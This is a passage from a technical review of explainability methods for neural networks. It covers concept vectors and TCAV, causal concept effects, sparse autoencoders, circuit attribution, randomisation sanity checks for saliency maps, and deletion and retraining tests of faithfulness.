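The −1.5 makes sense if it means that the lack of stripes counted against "zebra". The +3 credits stripes that are not in the picture, because the method subtracted stripes from an activation that never contained any. Schrouff and colleagues warn that a small subtraction makes every concept look unimportant, while a large one makes every direction look relevant.

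Ordinary images can also be poor references. Schrouff and colleagues trained a small network to tell vertical from horizontal bars. It gave a black image a 62% chance of being vertical and a white image a 100% chance. If the white image is the reference, there is almost no difference between its prediction and that of a correctly classified vertical bar, so there is almost nothing to explain.

### What contributions change in practice

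The bars were red or green, and colour was unrelated to the label. Changing a bar's colour altered the predicted probability by only about 0.001 on average, so the network hardly used colour. Yet colour could be read perfectly from every layer, and it was significant under TCAV in two out of three layers. With a black image as the reference, the contribution of colour was close to zero, while that of orientation was about +50 percentage points for vertical bars and about −50 for horizontal ones.

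A second result bears on Kim and colleagues' findings about bias. In a network trained on ImageNet, the class "basketball" had TCAV scores of 0.85 for a gender concept and 0.91 for a race concept. The average contributions of both were indistinguishable from those of vectors trained on shuffled labels, while the ball contributed most. Schrouff and colleagues say that this does not prove the model unbiased, and their own mathematics supplies a reason for caution. For the last layer of a two-class model, with a reference at which the output is 50%, the contribution reduces to

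cos²θ × (p − 0.5)

where p is the predicted probability and θ is the angle between the CAV and the class's weights. If a badly estimated vector has a cosine of 0.3, it gets only 9% of the difference, however much the true concept matters. The classifier for race was only 75% accurate, compared with about 99% for the ball and the other game-related concepts, so part of the gap may come from the quality of the vectors. Contributions also shrank sharply when there were few concept photographs for the number of units in the layer.

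The method still needs those photographs, and *Less is More* (2024) adds that it does not show where in the image the concept lies. A bigger limitation is that subtracting a CAV from an activation is different from removing the concept from the input. Schrouff and colleagues found inputs that looked identical to the originals and left the model's prediction unchanged, even though the concept classifier's output had flipped. A large move along a CAV may therefore correspond to no visible change.

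### Measuring the effect of a concept by editing the input

Yash Goyal, Been Kim and colleagues defined the causal concept effect in 2019. For changing a concept C from c to c′, it is

average of f(x) under do(C = c′) − average of f(x) under do(C = c)

The notation do(C = c) means setting the concept to c in the process that produces the inputs, rather than selecting inputs that already have it. Photographs that show stripes also tend to show grass, but changing the stripes does not change the grass unless stripes cause grass. For a single input, the effect is the model's output for the altered version minus its output for the original.

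The difficulty is getting the altered version. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing one aspect at a time, such as the food, and keeping everything else the same. A review that praised the lobster and the decor but complained about the waiter might be edited to complain about the lobster too. The originals and edits together came to 15,089 texts, and in 99% of cases most of five independent readers agreed that the edit had achieved its goal.

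The pairs measure a model's behaviour directly. A BERT model trained to predict star ratings raised its prediction by 1.90 stars on average when the food went from bad to good, close to the 1.84-star rise in people's own ratings. For service, its predictions rose by 1.42 stars and people's ratings by 0.98, so the model gave service too much weight.

Abraham and colleagues then tested whether explanation methods could predict these effects without seeing the edited reviews. Their simple baseline found another real review with the desired combination of aspects and compared the model's outputs for the two reviews. Overall, this baseline best captured both the direction and the size of the effects, ahead of TCAV and most of the others. INLP, which removes a concept's directions from the activation and reruns the rest of the model, tied with the best on direction alone.

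TCAV was at a disadvantage in this test because Abraham and colleagues used its conceptual sensitivities as predictions of the effect, and a sensitivity does not depend on what the concept changes to. For a review that praised the food, TCAV gave the same numbers whether the edit turned the praise into a complaint or deleted it. The first edit lowered the rating by 1.90 stars on average and the second by 0.82, so no single prediction could match both. However, INLP did not use the direction of the change either, so the missing information does not fully explain TCAV's poor result. Unlike INLP, which computes the output after an actual change, TCAV extrapolates from a slope.

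### Successors for large language models

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) generate texts from a simulation instead of having people edit them. They write equations for how concepts influence one another, draw concept values from these equations, and have GPT-4o turn the values into a job applicant's statement, a patient's account of symptoms or an interview with a nurse. To change a concept, they alter its value, recompute everything that depends on it, and generate the text again with the same random inputs.

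This comes closer to changing a concept in the world, and it shows that a concept's effect can be defined in more than one way. In one pair of interviews, changing the nurse from a man to a woman also moved her from psychiatry to intensive care, because gender influences department in the equations. The measured effect of gender therefore includes the effect of changing departments. An employer who wants to know whether a model treats men and women in the same department alike needs a comparison that holds the department fixed.

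Toker and colleagues could run a concept attribution method only on three small models they had trained themselves. They used TCAV's vectors with ConceptSHAP, which divides credit among concepts by Shapley value, and measured the fraction of concept pairs it ranked correctly by effect. It averaged 0.41 over the three models and three datasets, while a random order would average 0.5. The best method, which matches each text with similar texts that have the new concept value, averaged 0.87 on the same models. This is a poor result for the concept vectors, but it doesn't test the TCAV score itself. ConceptSHAP measures how much each concept helps to preserve a model's accuracy, and ranking concepts this way may give a different order from ranking them by causal effect.

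The ranking of methods also depends on how a benchmark produces its "true" effects. In an earlier study on CEBaB, editing the text with a language model worked better than matching, but on LIBERTy matching was clearly better. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models imitate human editors well, which helps when human edits are the standard. By the same reasoning, matching has an advantage on LIBERTy because the texts it retrieves come from the same artificial process as the correct answers.

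Researchers also use edited inputs to check language models' explanations of their own answers. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares the concepts a model cites in its explanations with their estimated causal effects on its answers. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) trains models on such comparisons to name the information that influenced an answer. For chest X-rays, *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) blanks out a box around each anatomical region and reports the region whose removal changes the output most. Blanking gave a stronger signal than realistic editing, though some of that signal may be the model's response to an unnatural image.

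### Concepts that nobody named

All these methods start from a list of concepts. ACE, a follow-up to TCAV, builds the list automatically. It cuts photographs into segments and groups those with similar activations. Each group then provides the examples for a concept vector. One group might contain patches of striped coat and another patches of grass, but a person has to look at the patches and name each group.

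Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do without segments. They rewrite an activation as a sum of directions,

a = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e

where each dⱼ is a fixed direction, fⱼ is the strength of internal feature j in this input, b is a constant and e is the part the SAE fails to reproduce. Integrated gradients can treat these strengths as its inputs, so the contribution of internal feature j is

(fⱼ − fⱼ′) × average of ∇h · dⱼ along the path

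An internal feature that is inactive in both the input and the reference has a contribution of zero, as stripes do for the plain horse. The strengths add up to the activation, so the contributions sum to the change in output if the analyst counts e as one more term. Schrouff and colleagues' concept contributions lack this property.

Path integration also works for ordinary units. Lundstrom and colleagues describe an early version, conductance (2018), which adds up the gradient that flows through a unit as the input moves from the baseline to the photograph. They extend it to find the units responsible for one region of an attribution map, such as a zebra's flank.

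### Ranking a network's connections

In language models, researchers use the same idea to find a circuit, the small set of components and connections that carries out a task. Activation patching measures a connection's importance exactly. The analyst runs the model on a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", replaces the value passing along one connection with the value from a sentence with different names, and records how far the model's score for "Mary" relative to "John" falls. A large model has too many connections to patch one by one.

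Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each change in activation by the gradient. Saturation makes this estimate inaccurate, as it does for gradient times input. The remedy is to average the gradient over a few steps between the two sentences, with the second sentence as the baseline. This baseline is at least a real input, and it defines a specific comparison.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared such rankings. They kept the top-ranked connections, from 0.1% of them up to all, and replaced the rest with values from the other sentence. The error is the average gap between the reduced model's behaviour and the full model's, so 0 is best. They also trained a network with a known circuit and measured how often a connection inside it ranked above one outside. The averages below cover the 11 combinations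 of model and task on which all four methods ran:

| Ranking method | Average error | Error: names, Qwen-2.5 | Error: hard science questions, Llama-3.1 | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| One gradient | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Integrated, path between inputs | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Integrated, path between activations | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

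Mueller and colleagues conclude that integrating gradients between inputs works best on average. But its lead over using a single gradient is small and comes mostly from the names task on Qwen-2.5. Both methods beat a random ranking by a much larger margin.

Exact patching was not always best either. It was excellent on one model but poor on another, perhaps because it was so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples. It also measures the effect of each connection separately, and these effects need not add up to the combined effect, as with the toy zebra detector.

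RelP, a more recent alternative, changes the rules of the backward pass instead of averaging gradients over a path. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses it in place of integrated gradients on the same benchmark and reports that it works well.

### Testing a hypothesis or looking for one

A separate part of MIB tested whether SAE features are good units for finding a concept. In one task, the model completes a sentence about which continent Paris is on. The researchers replace some units or internal features with their values for another city. The answer should then change to that city's continent, while answers about language or country should stay the same. For Gemma-2, averaged over layers, this worked 64% of the time with SAE features, 66% with ordinary neurons, and 75% with directions trained specifically for the concept. Results on the other tasks were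 similar.

This result gives some support to using named concepts. An auditor who already has a specific question, such as whether a model uses gender, does better to train a direction for that concept than to search for it in a ready-made dictionary. But the test covered only concepts the researchers had specified, and the main purpose of an SAE is to find concepts nobody thought of. The test also selected SAE features by training rather than by their gradients, so it does not show how well path-integrated contributions would rank them.

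The argument for discovering concepts is that a list of named concepts can leave out what the model uses. Schrouff and colleagues showed participants the contributions of several concepts to a network's "zebra" score. For a cross between a donkey and a zebra, which the network did not label a zebra, every contribution was zero. Participants questioned whether the list included enough concepts and whether zero contributions could be trusted to explain why the network had not chosen the label. The contributions alone could not settle these doubts. The unexplained share that Rane and colleagues report can at least indicate that something is missing.

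When a method discovers concepts instead of testing ones chosen in advance, the difficulty shifts to naming them. Suppose an internal feature is active for zebras, barcodes and pedestrian crossings. "Stripes", "parallel edges" and "strong contrast" all fit, but they imply different responses to a chessboard and a faded zebra. Choosing between them requires new images that separate the possibilities, so researchers still have to test named concepts.

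*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) combines the two approaches for text. A language model reads examples with their predicted labels and proposes concepts that distinguish them. It then edits one concept at a time, such as changing a "mushy" papaya to a "firm" one, and the method checks that the fruit's colour has stayed the same. The edits test how the model being explained responds to each proposed concept. But the proposals come from the texts and not from that model's activations, so the method could still miss a pattern that is hard to put into words. Searching the activations for candidates and then testing their names with edited inputs would cover more. An internal feature that contributes heavily but fits no name is best reported as unexplained.

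## Randomisation tests of explanations

An edge detector is a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. It turns a photograph of a bird into an outline that looks much like a saliency map, although it uses no network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used this comparison to argue that people cannot tell by eye whether a map describes the network or only the photograph. They proposed a test that erases what the network has learned and checks whether the map changes.

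Their argument has three steps:

1. Someone debugging a model needs an explanation that depends on what the model learned.
2. A network with random weights has learned nothing, and a network trained on shuffled labels has learned no real connection between images and labels.
3. If a method gives such a network the same explanation as the properly trained one, the explanation does not depend on what the model learned, so it cannot help with debugging.

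Later critics accept the general idea but disagree about how to measure whether two explanations are "the same" and how much an accurate explanation should change.

### Three ways to destroy what a network learned

Adebayo and colleagues damaged networks in three ways:

- Cascading randomisation replaces the weights with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working down. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 stages, and no learned weights remained after the last one.
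- Single-layer randomisation replaces the weights of one layer and leaves the others alone.
- Label randomisation shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it gets more than 95% of the training examples right. The network can only do this by memorising them, so on new images it does no better than guessing.

They also used smaller networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on a similar collection of clothing pictures. To compare the maps from before and after, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. They calculated it both with and without the signs of the attributions. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM) and a comparison of edge directions, which more closely reflect how similar two pictures look.

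| Method | Random weights | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | map changes | map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | map changes | map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Guided Backpropagation | no change | some change, but the map still marks most of the digit |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | outline stays, signs change | outline stays, signs change |

Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, also did not change when the weights were randomised. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass the test, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. The failures are consistent with earlier theoretical work by Weili Nie and colleagues, who found that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

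### Integrated gradients: the same picture with different numbers

Integrated gradients had mixed results. After several stages of randomising Inception v3, the map of a junco still showed the bird's shape, and the measures that ignore signs stayed high. But the signed rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

Two of the method's inventors had already replied to an earlier workshop version of the study. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, traced the apparent lack of change to two choices in the analysis: ignoring signs, and counting pixels whose attribution is zero whatever the network does. A ten-pixel image shows how much these choices matter. Eight pixels are black and two are white, the baseline is black, and two linear networks give these attributions:

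| Pixel | Trained network | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight black pixels | 0 | 0 |
| First white pixel | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Second white pixel | −0.3 | 0.9 |

The two networks' attributions disagree completely on the white pixels, and the signed rank correlation is −1. Ignoring the signs raises it to 0.98, because the same eight black pixels rank last for both networks.

MNIST digits are similar, since nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical one are black. On 50 digits, Sundararajan and Taly found that the unsigned correlation stayed close to 1 as they randomised the network, while the signed correlation fell to 0.0. When they left out the black pixels but still ignored the signs, the correlation fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. The remaining correlation comes from multiplying by the pixel's difference from the baseline. For a black baseline, this difference is the pixel's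 brightness, which is the same for every network. To check this, they multiplied digits by unrelated random numbers, and the results had an average correlation of 0.424.

The reply shows that the numbers depend on the weights. It covers only integrated gradients on MNIST, however, and the point about zeros does not carry over to ordinary photographs, which have few perfectly black pixels. Multiplication by the input does carry over, and Adebayo and colleagues reached the same explanation. For a linear model with weights w, integrated gradients gives (x − x′) × w, so random weights produce a noisy copy of the image. (They print half this amount, which would violate completeness.)

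In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of the multiplication by leaving it out. Without it, the SSIM between the maps from before and after randomisation was about half as high on an Inception network. On a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, the similarity fell to about zero with or without the multiplication, probably because the attributions for the many numbers in a word's embedding largely cancel when added up. They advise users to compare maps with and without the multiplication. The version without it is useful for this check, but it doesn't satisfy completeness.

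Sundararajan and Taly concede that people who work with images look at the pictures rather than the numbers, and that nobody yet knew how viewers interpret the difference between a real map and a random one. They recommend showing positive and negative attributions separately. In their own pictures, parts of a figure 8 flipped from positive to negative as the network became random, and whole strokes broke into disconnected pieces. Adebayo and colleagues also drew maps that distinguished positive from negative attributions, but thought an analyst might still mistake the map of a network trained on random labels for a genuine one. Neither group tested how viewers interpret these maps.

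The result of a randomisation test depends on how the attributions are displayed as well as how they are calculated. Signed integrated gradients pass the test, but an unsigned heat map of the same values can hide nearly everything that distinguishes a trained network from an untrained one.

### When an accurate map should stay the same

Adebayo and colleagues also analysed a simple network that slides one 3-by-3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are active. This pattern is constant in flat areas and changes at edges, so the gradient map shows the outlines of objects even if the filter is random. Because the gradient is exact, the outlines accurately describe how this untrained network responds to the image. Some resemblance between the maps from before and after randomisation therefore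 does not necessarily mean the method is flawed.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used this point to object to the choice of tasks. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A map of the trained network should mark the digit, and a map of an untrained network may reasonably mark it too, so their similarity is not evidence for or against the method. ImageNet photographs, which tend to have one centred object, could cause the same problem.

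They therefore designed tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the image. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. In another, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. For both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation, the trained networks' maps marked the relevant object and looked different from those of untrained networks. In the espresso example, the untrained network's map covered both photographs.

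This refutes the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on the model, but the evidence consists of example maps for only two methods. The practical problem found in the 2018 study also remains. Someone debugging an ordinary ImageNet classifier with Guided Backpropagation could get almost the same map from a network that had learned nothing. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that both methods pass on suitable tasks, and that the test therefore gives no reason to prefer one of them.

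Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found another reason for maps to stay similar. Cascading randomisation starts at the top, so the lower layers keep their trained weights at first. If those layers do not respond to the grass in a photograph, the layers above cannot respond to it either, whether their weights are trained or random. An accurate map therefore marks the grass as unimportant in both cases.

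Strong activations also tend to stay influential when weights are randomised. Suppose two groups contain the same number of activations, every activation in the strong group is at least ten times as large as every activation in the weak group, and a unit in the next layer gets random weights. By Binder and colleagues' theorem, if the strong group's total contribution to that unit is positive, the weak group's total exceeds it at most about 3% of the time.

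Some networks also have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores because most of the signal bypassed that layer. An explanation that changed completely after the randomisation would therefore have been wrong about this network.

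These arguments apply only while part of the network is intact, so they do not explain why Guided Backpropagation's maps looked the same in the 2018 tests even when every layer was random.

### Why noise gets the best score

The similarity measures have a flaw of their own. For two patches A and B taken from the same place in two maps, SSIM is

(2μ_A μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

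where the μs are the average values, σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances, σ_AB is the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the averages are equal and both variances are 1, the result is close to the covariance. Suppose a trained and a partly randomised network really do respond to an image in similar ways, so that accurate maps of them have a covariance of 0.6. An accurate method then gets an SSIM of about 0.6, while a method that produces fresh random noise each time gets about 0. Since the test counts low similarity as success, the noise wins.

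Binder and colleagues prove a general version of this result and show that it affects real methods, because gradients in deep ReLU networks fluctuate almost like noise. Part of the gradient's good result in 2018 may therefore come from its noisiness. They also note that Guided Backpropagation clearly outperforms the gradient and integrated gradients in tests that cover the highest-ranked parts of a photograph and measure the drop in the model's score. They conclude that the similarity score can show only whether randomisation affects an explanation, and should not be used to rank the methods that pass.

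### Repaired tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two replacements that avoid the problem of intact lower layers, either by randomising from the bottom up or by comparing only the original network with a fully random one.

The smooth version makes 50 slightly noisy copies of the input, averages their attributions, and compares the averages from before and after randomisation. This removes much of the noise that had improved the scores of gradient methods, so those methods scored worse. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods narrowed only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

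The efficient version does not compare the maps with each other at all. It sorts each map's attribution values into a histogram and calculates the histogram's entropy, which is low if most values fall into a few bins and high if they are spread evenly. The score is the relative rise in entropy after randomising the whole network:

(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

If 90% of the values are in one bin and 10% in another, the entropy is 0.33. If randomisation makes the split even, the entropy rises to 0.69 and the score is about 1.1.

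This version avoids the bias towards noise, but it assumes that a random network should have a more complex explanation, which is not always true. If randomisation shuffles the weights of a linear model, the gradient map contains the same numbers in different places. Its histogram does not change, so its score is 0, even though the gradient describes both models exactly.

The efficient version ranked Guided Backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 conclusion. In some settings it also ranked Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad slightly below an attribution made of random numbers. Hedström and colleagues then measured how reliable the tests were, on a scale from 0 to 1 where a test scores higher if its results stay stable under minor disturbances and change under major ones. One of the new versions scored highest in each of 16 settings, but the improvement was small on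 average: the efficient version scored 0.65, the smooth one 0.62 and the original 0.61.

The explanations from all ten methods, including Guided Backpropagation, changed at least somewhat when the network was randomised, and Hedström and colleagues count this as a pass for each method. Adebayo and colleagues had reported no change for Guided Backpropagation, so even the yes-or-no version of the test depends on how much change counts as a pass, and there is no agreed threshold.

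### Randomising the examples behind a concept

An analyst can test concept explanations by randomising the examples instead of the network. TCAV's significance test and Pfau and colleagues' permutation test both do this, but neither shows what a stable concept vector represents.

*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) sets out nine checks to run before using a set of prompts to read concepts from a model's neurons. Two of them compare the reading with what random sampling or the arithmetic alone would produce. The paper sensibly says that if either fails, the analyst should not read any concepts from the neurons. The other seven, such as measuring how much the reading depends on prompt length, have no pass mark. The analyst reports their results as limits on what the reading can support.

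### Sparse autoencoders on untrained language models

Researchers have also applied the random-weights test to SAEs, because the internal features of SAEs come with persuasive descriptions too. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters then described 100 internal features from each SAE. To score each description, the same model used it to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the internal feature.

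The trained and random models got similar scores in many settings, especially among the larger models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, which destroys any consistent link between a word and its activation. Scores in this control were close to chance, so the measure can detect the absence of structure.

The likely reason is that a random network still passes on information about which word it received. An internal feature that is active only for the word "zebra" can arise without training and is easy to describe correctly. Heap and colleagues found that internal features in random models did tend to respond to one or a few tokens. In trained models, but not in random ones, the internal features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. A high score therefore means that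 the description predicts when the internal feature is active. A comparison with a random model can help to show whether the model also learned anything interesting.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. They began with artificial activations. Each was a mixture of about 20 out of 3,200 known directions, some of which were much more common than others. Four SAE designs each reproduced about 71% of the variation in these activations, but three found only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth found 43%.

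For real activations, from the language model Gemma-2-2B, nobody knows the true directions. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared fully trained SAEs with three handicapped versions. One has random directions that never change. Another may adjust its random directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The third has learned directions, but random weights largely determine which inputs activate each internal feature. With about 160 internal features active at a time, the results included:

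| Measure | Fully trained | Directions near a random start | Fixed random directions | Random activation patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Success at editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | about 0.6 | 0.63 |

Descriptions also predicted activity almost as well for the version near a random start as for the fully trained one, with scores of 0.88 and 0.90. Another test uses a single internal feature to recognise a concept, such as a person's profession. At one setting, even fixed random directions scored 0.70 on this test, the same as full training. With more than 73,000 features to choose from, one may fit a concept by chance.

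Korznikov and colleagues' claim that their random versions match trained SAEs holds mainly for the version that can still learn a good deal. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. Even if it starts perpendicular to a useful direction, it can reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, whereas two random directions in a space of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The versions with truly random parts did clearly worse at reproducing activations and editing facts. The results are still a strong warning about the scores, because an SAE can score well with directions that training has only partly shaped. They do not show that trained SAEs have learned nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues do not claim this.

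### Testing the benchmarks with a perfect answer

A benchmark should give a random sparse autoencoder (SAE) a poor score and a perfect one the best score. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked this for SAEBench, the standard collection of tests. He compared 35 trained SAEs with an ideal one that had the correct directions and activations built in, using artificial data with 16,384 known internal features.

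One test, spurious correlation removal, trains a probe on biased data, for instance with only male doctors. It then deletes the internal features most closely associated with the irrelevant attribute and measures how much of the bias disappears. With the usual ten deletions, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 deletions, SAEs whose directions matched the true ones more closely tended to score lower (rank correlation −0.64). On a real language model, the score at this setting fell as the SAEs received more training. Scores on a related test, targeted probe perturbation, fell in the same way. Chanin advises against using either test.

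Tests that use a few internal features to recognise a concept did better, with correlations of up to 0.87 with the true quality, but they are noisy. Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. For the standard single-feature version, two SAEs tested once each must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. Korznikov and colleagues compared full and handicapped SAEs on such a test, using single runs, and found gaps of 0.001 to 0.07, so the smaller ones may be due to chance. A newer version with 113 datasets instead of 5 needs a difference of only 0.004. It was the most reliable test in the audit, although it also had trouble distinguishing SAEs of similar design.

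### What a failure rules out, and what a pass allows

A failed randomisation test is informative only if the comparison was fair. It should keep the signs of the attributions and leave out features whose attribution is zero by construction. Every layer should be randomised, including the lowest, and the task should be one where trained and untrained networks ought to rely on different parts of the input. If the explanation still stays the same, it cannot show what the model learned, so it is unsuitable for debugging or for auditing the effects of training. It may still be useful for tasks that do not depend on training, such as outlining objects.

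Passing a randomisation test shows only that an explanation depends on the model's weights in some way. Imagine a program that uses a network's weights to seed a random number generator and prints the resulting noise as a saliency map. Any change to the weights produces an unrelated map, so the program passes, yet the map contains no information about the prediction. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, still classifies the randomisation test under "fidelity", which could lead readers to take a pass as evidence of faithfulness. Showing that an explanation depends on the weights in the right way requires comparing it with what the trained model does.

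## Tests by deletion, planted errors and human use

A test of faithfulness compares an explanation with what the trained model does. An explanation can also be plausible, meaning it matches what people expect, or useful, meaning people make better decisions with it than without it. It can do well on one of these and badly on another.

For example, in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs on photographs in which every bird had a sky behind it and every dog a bamboo forest. When shown only the backgrounds, the network classified sky as "bird" and bamboo as "dog" 97% of the time, so it had learned the backgrounds. A faithful attribution map should therefore mark the background. The researchers compared the maps of 15 attribution methods with a mask that gave the background all the importance. Integrated gradients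 scored highest, with 0.70 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match.

They then asked 54 people, most with some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells such models. The testers judged networks that sorted dogs into ten breeds. One of these networks had learned a different background for each breed. The testers saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the model was ready for sale:

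| Maps shown | Average rating, sound network | Average rating, network that relies on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With each method, most testers said that the flawed network's map did not highlight the part of the image they expected. For integrated gradients, then, the maps were faithful by the mask test and implausible to the testers, and they were no use for the decision, since the flawed network got the slightly higher rating. (The mask scores come from the bird-and-dog network and the ratings from the dog-breed networks, so the comparison is not exact.)

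Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective models from attributions. That seems too strong for the other two methods, whose ratings fell by 1.5 and 1.8 points. The testers saw the flawed network's predictions on images with the backgrounds it had learned, so those predictions were presumably right, and the maps probably lowered the ratings. For other defects, such as random training labels, people mostly judged the model by its wrong predictions and hardly used the maps.

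### Deleting features and putting them back

The usual test of faithfulness removes features and records how the model's output score changes. A deletion test removes them in order of attribution, highest first. If the ranking is right, the score should fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is good. An insertion test starts from an empty input and adds features in the same order, so the score should rise quickly and a large area is good.

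Suppose a photograph of a zebra has four patches: head, flank, legs and grass. A detector outputs 1 if it can see the head and at least one striped patch (flank or legs), and 0 otherwise. Here are three rankings and their scores:

| Ranking, highest first | Score during deletion | Area | Score during insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| head, flank, legs, grass | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.125 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.625 |
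| flank, head, legs, grass | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.375 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.625 |
| grass, legs, flank, head | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.625 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.125 |

The area is the average height of the curve when straight lines join the five points. Ranking the flank above the head makes the deletion result worse, because the legs still supply stripes after the flank is deleted. The insertion result is the same for both rankings, because the detector does not respond until both the head and the flank are present. Many benchmarks subtract the deletion area from the insertion area, which gives 0.5, 0.25 and −0.5.

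Both tests use only the order of the attributions. A method that gave the head 0.9 and the flank 0.05 would score the same as one that gave them 0.5 and 0.4. Completeness, the main attraction of integrated gradients, therefore doesn't improve a method's score in these tests.

The deleted part of a real photograph has to be filled with something, so the score may drop only because the image looks unlike anything in the training data, as with the zebra's grey-painted flank. The filling also favours methods whose baseline resembles it. Binder and colleagues used pieces of a blurred copy to keep the images more natural, but still describe the results as outlier-like. Higgs and colleagues point out that physical laws tie a weather model's features together, so changing one at a time gives states that cannot occur. They suggest changing physically linked variables as a group.

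### Retraining after the deletion

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share of each image's pixels with a constant.
3. Train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy.
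4. Compare this with the accuracy of a network retrained after the same number of pixels were removed at random.

ROAR trains a new network on images with the top-ranked pixels removed, so a drop in accuracy reflects lost information rather than unfamiliarity with altered images. But the new network is not the one that needed explaining. Suppose two measurements are copies of each other, and a model uses only the first. A faithful explanation ranks the first one top. When that measurement is removed, the new model learns from the copy and is just as accurate, so the faithful explanation scores badly. ROAR therefore measures which features carry information that the rest of the input doesn't supply. This is a property of the data, and the original model may have used different features.

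On three collections of photographs, Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels ranked highest by integrated gradients, the plain gradient or Guided Backpropagation and retrained the network. Accuracy fell no more than when they removed random pixels, and often less. A squared version of SmoothGrad did much better. This test probably puts speckled maps at a disadvantage, because a retrained network can learn to fill in a missing pixel from its neighbours.

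In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) add the practical objection that people often have to explain a model they cannot access, let alone retrain.

### Where integrated gradients ranks

How well integrated gradients ranks depends heavily on the test. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation beat it in the deletion test of Binder and colleagues, but Guided Backpropagation did no better than chance under ROAR. Sarpong and Commey note that even evaluations on the same benchmarks lead to incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

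More recent results are also mixed. On photographs, newer path methods clearly beat integrated gradients with a black baseline. On the tokens in a language model's prompt, gradient times input usually did as well as integrated gradients or better. Integrated gradients did slightly better than a single gradient at ranking the connections inside language models.

The baseline may explain part of this pattern, since only the connection rankings used a real input as the baseline, but the tasks differ in other ways too. Still, the baseline's possible effect suggests that a low rank with a black baseline should not count against the method in general.

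### When methods disagree about one prediction

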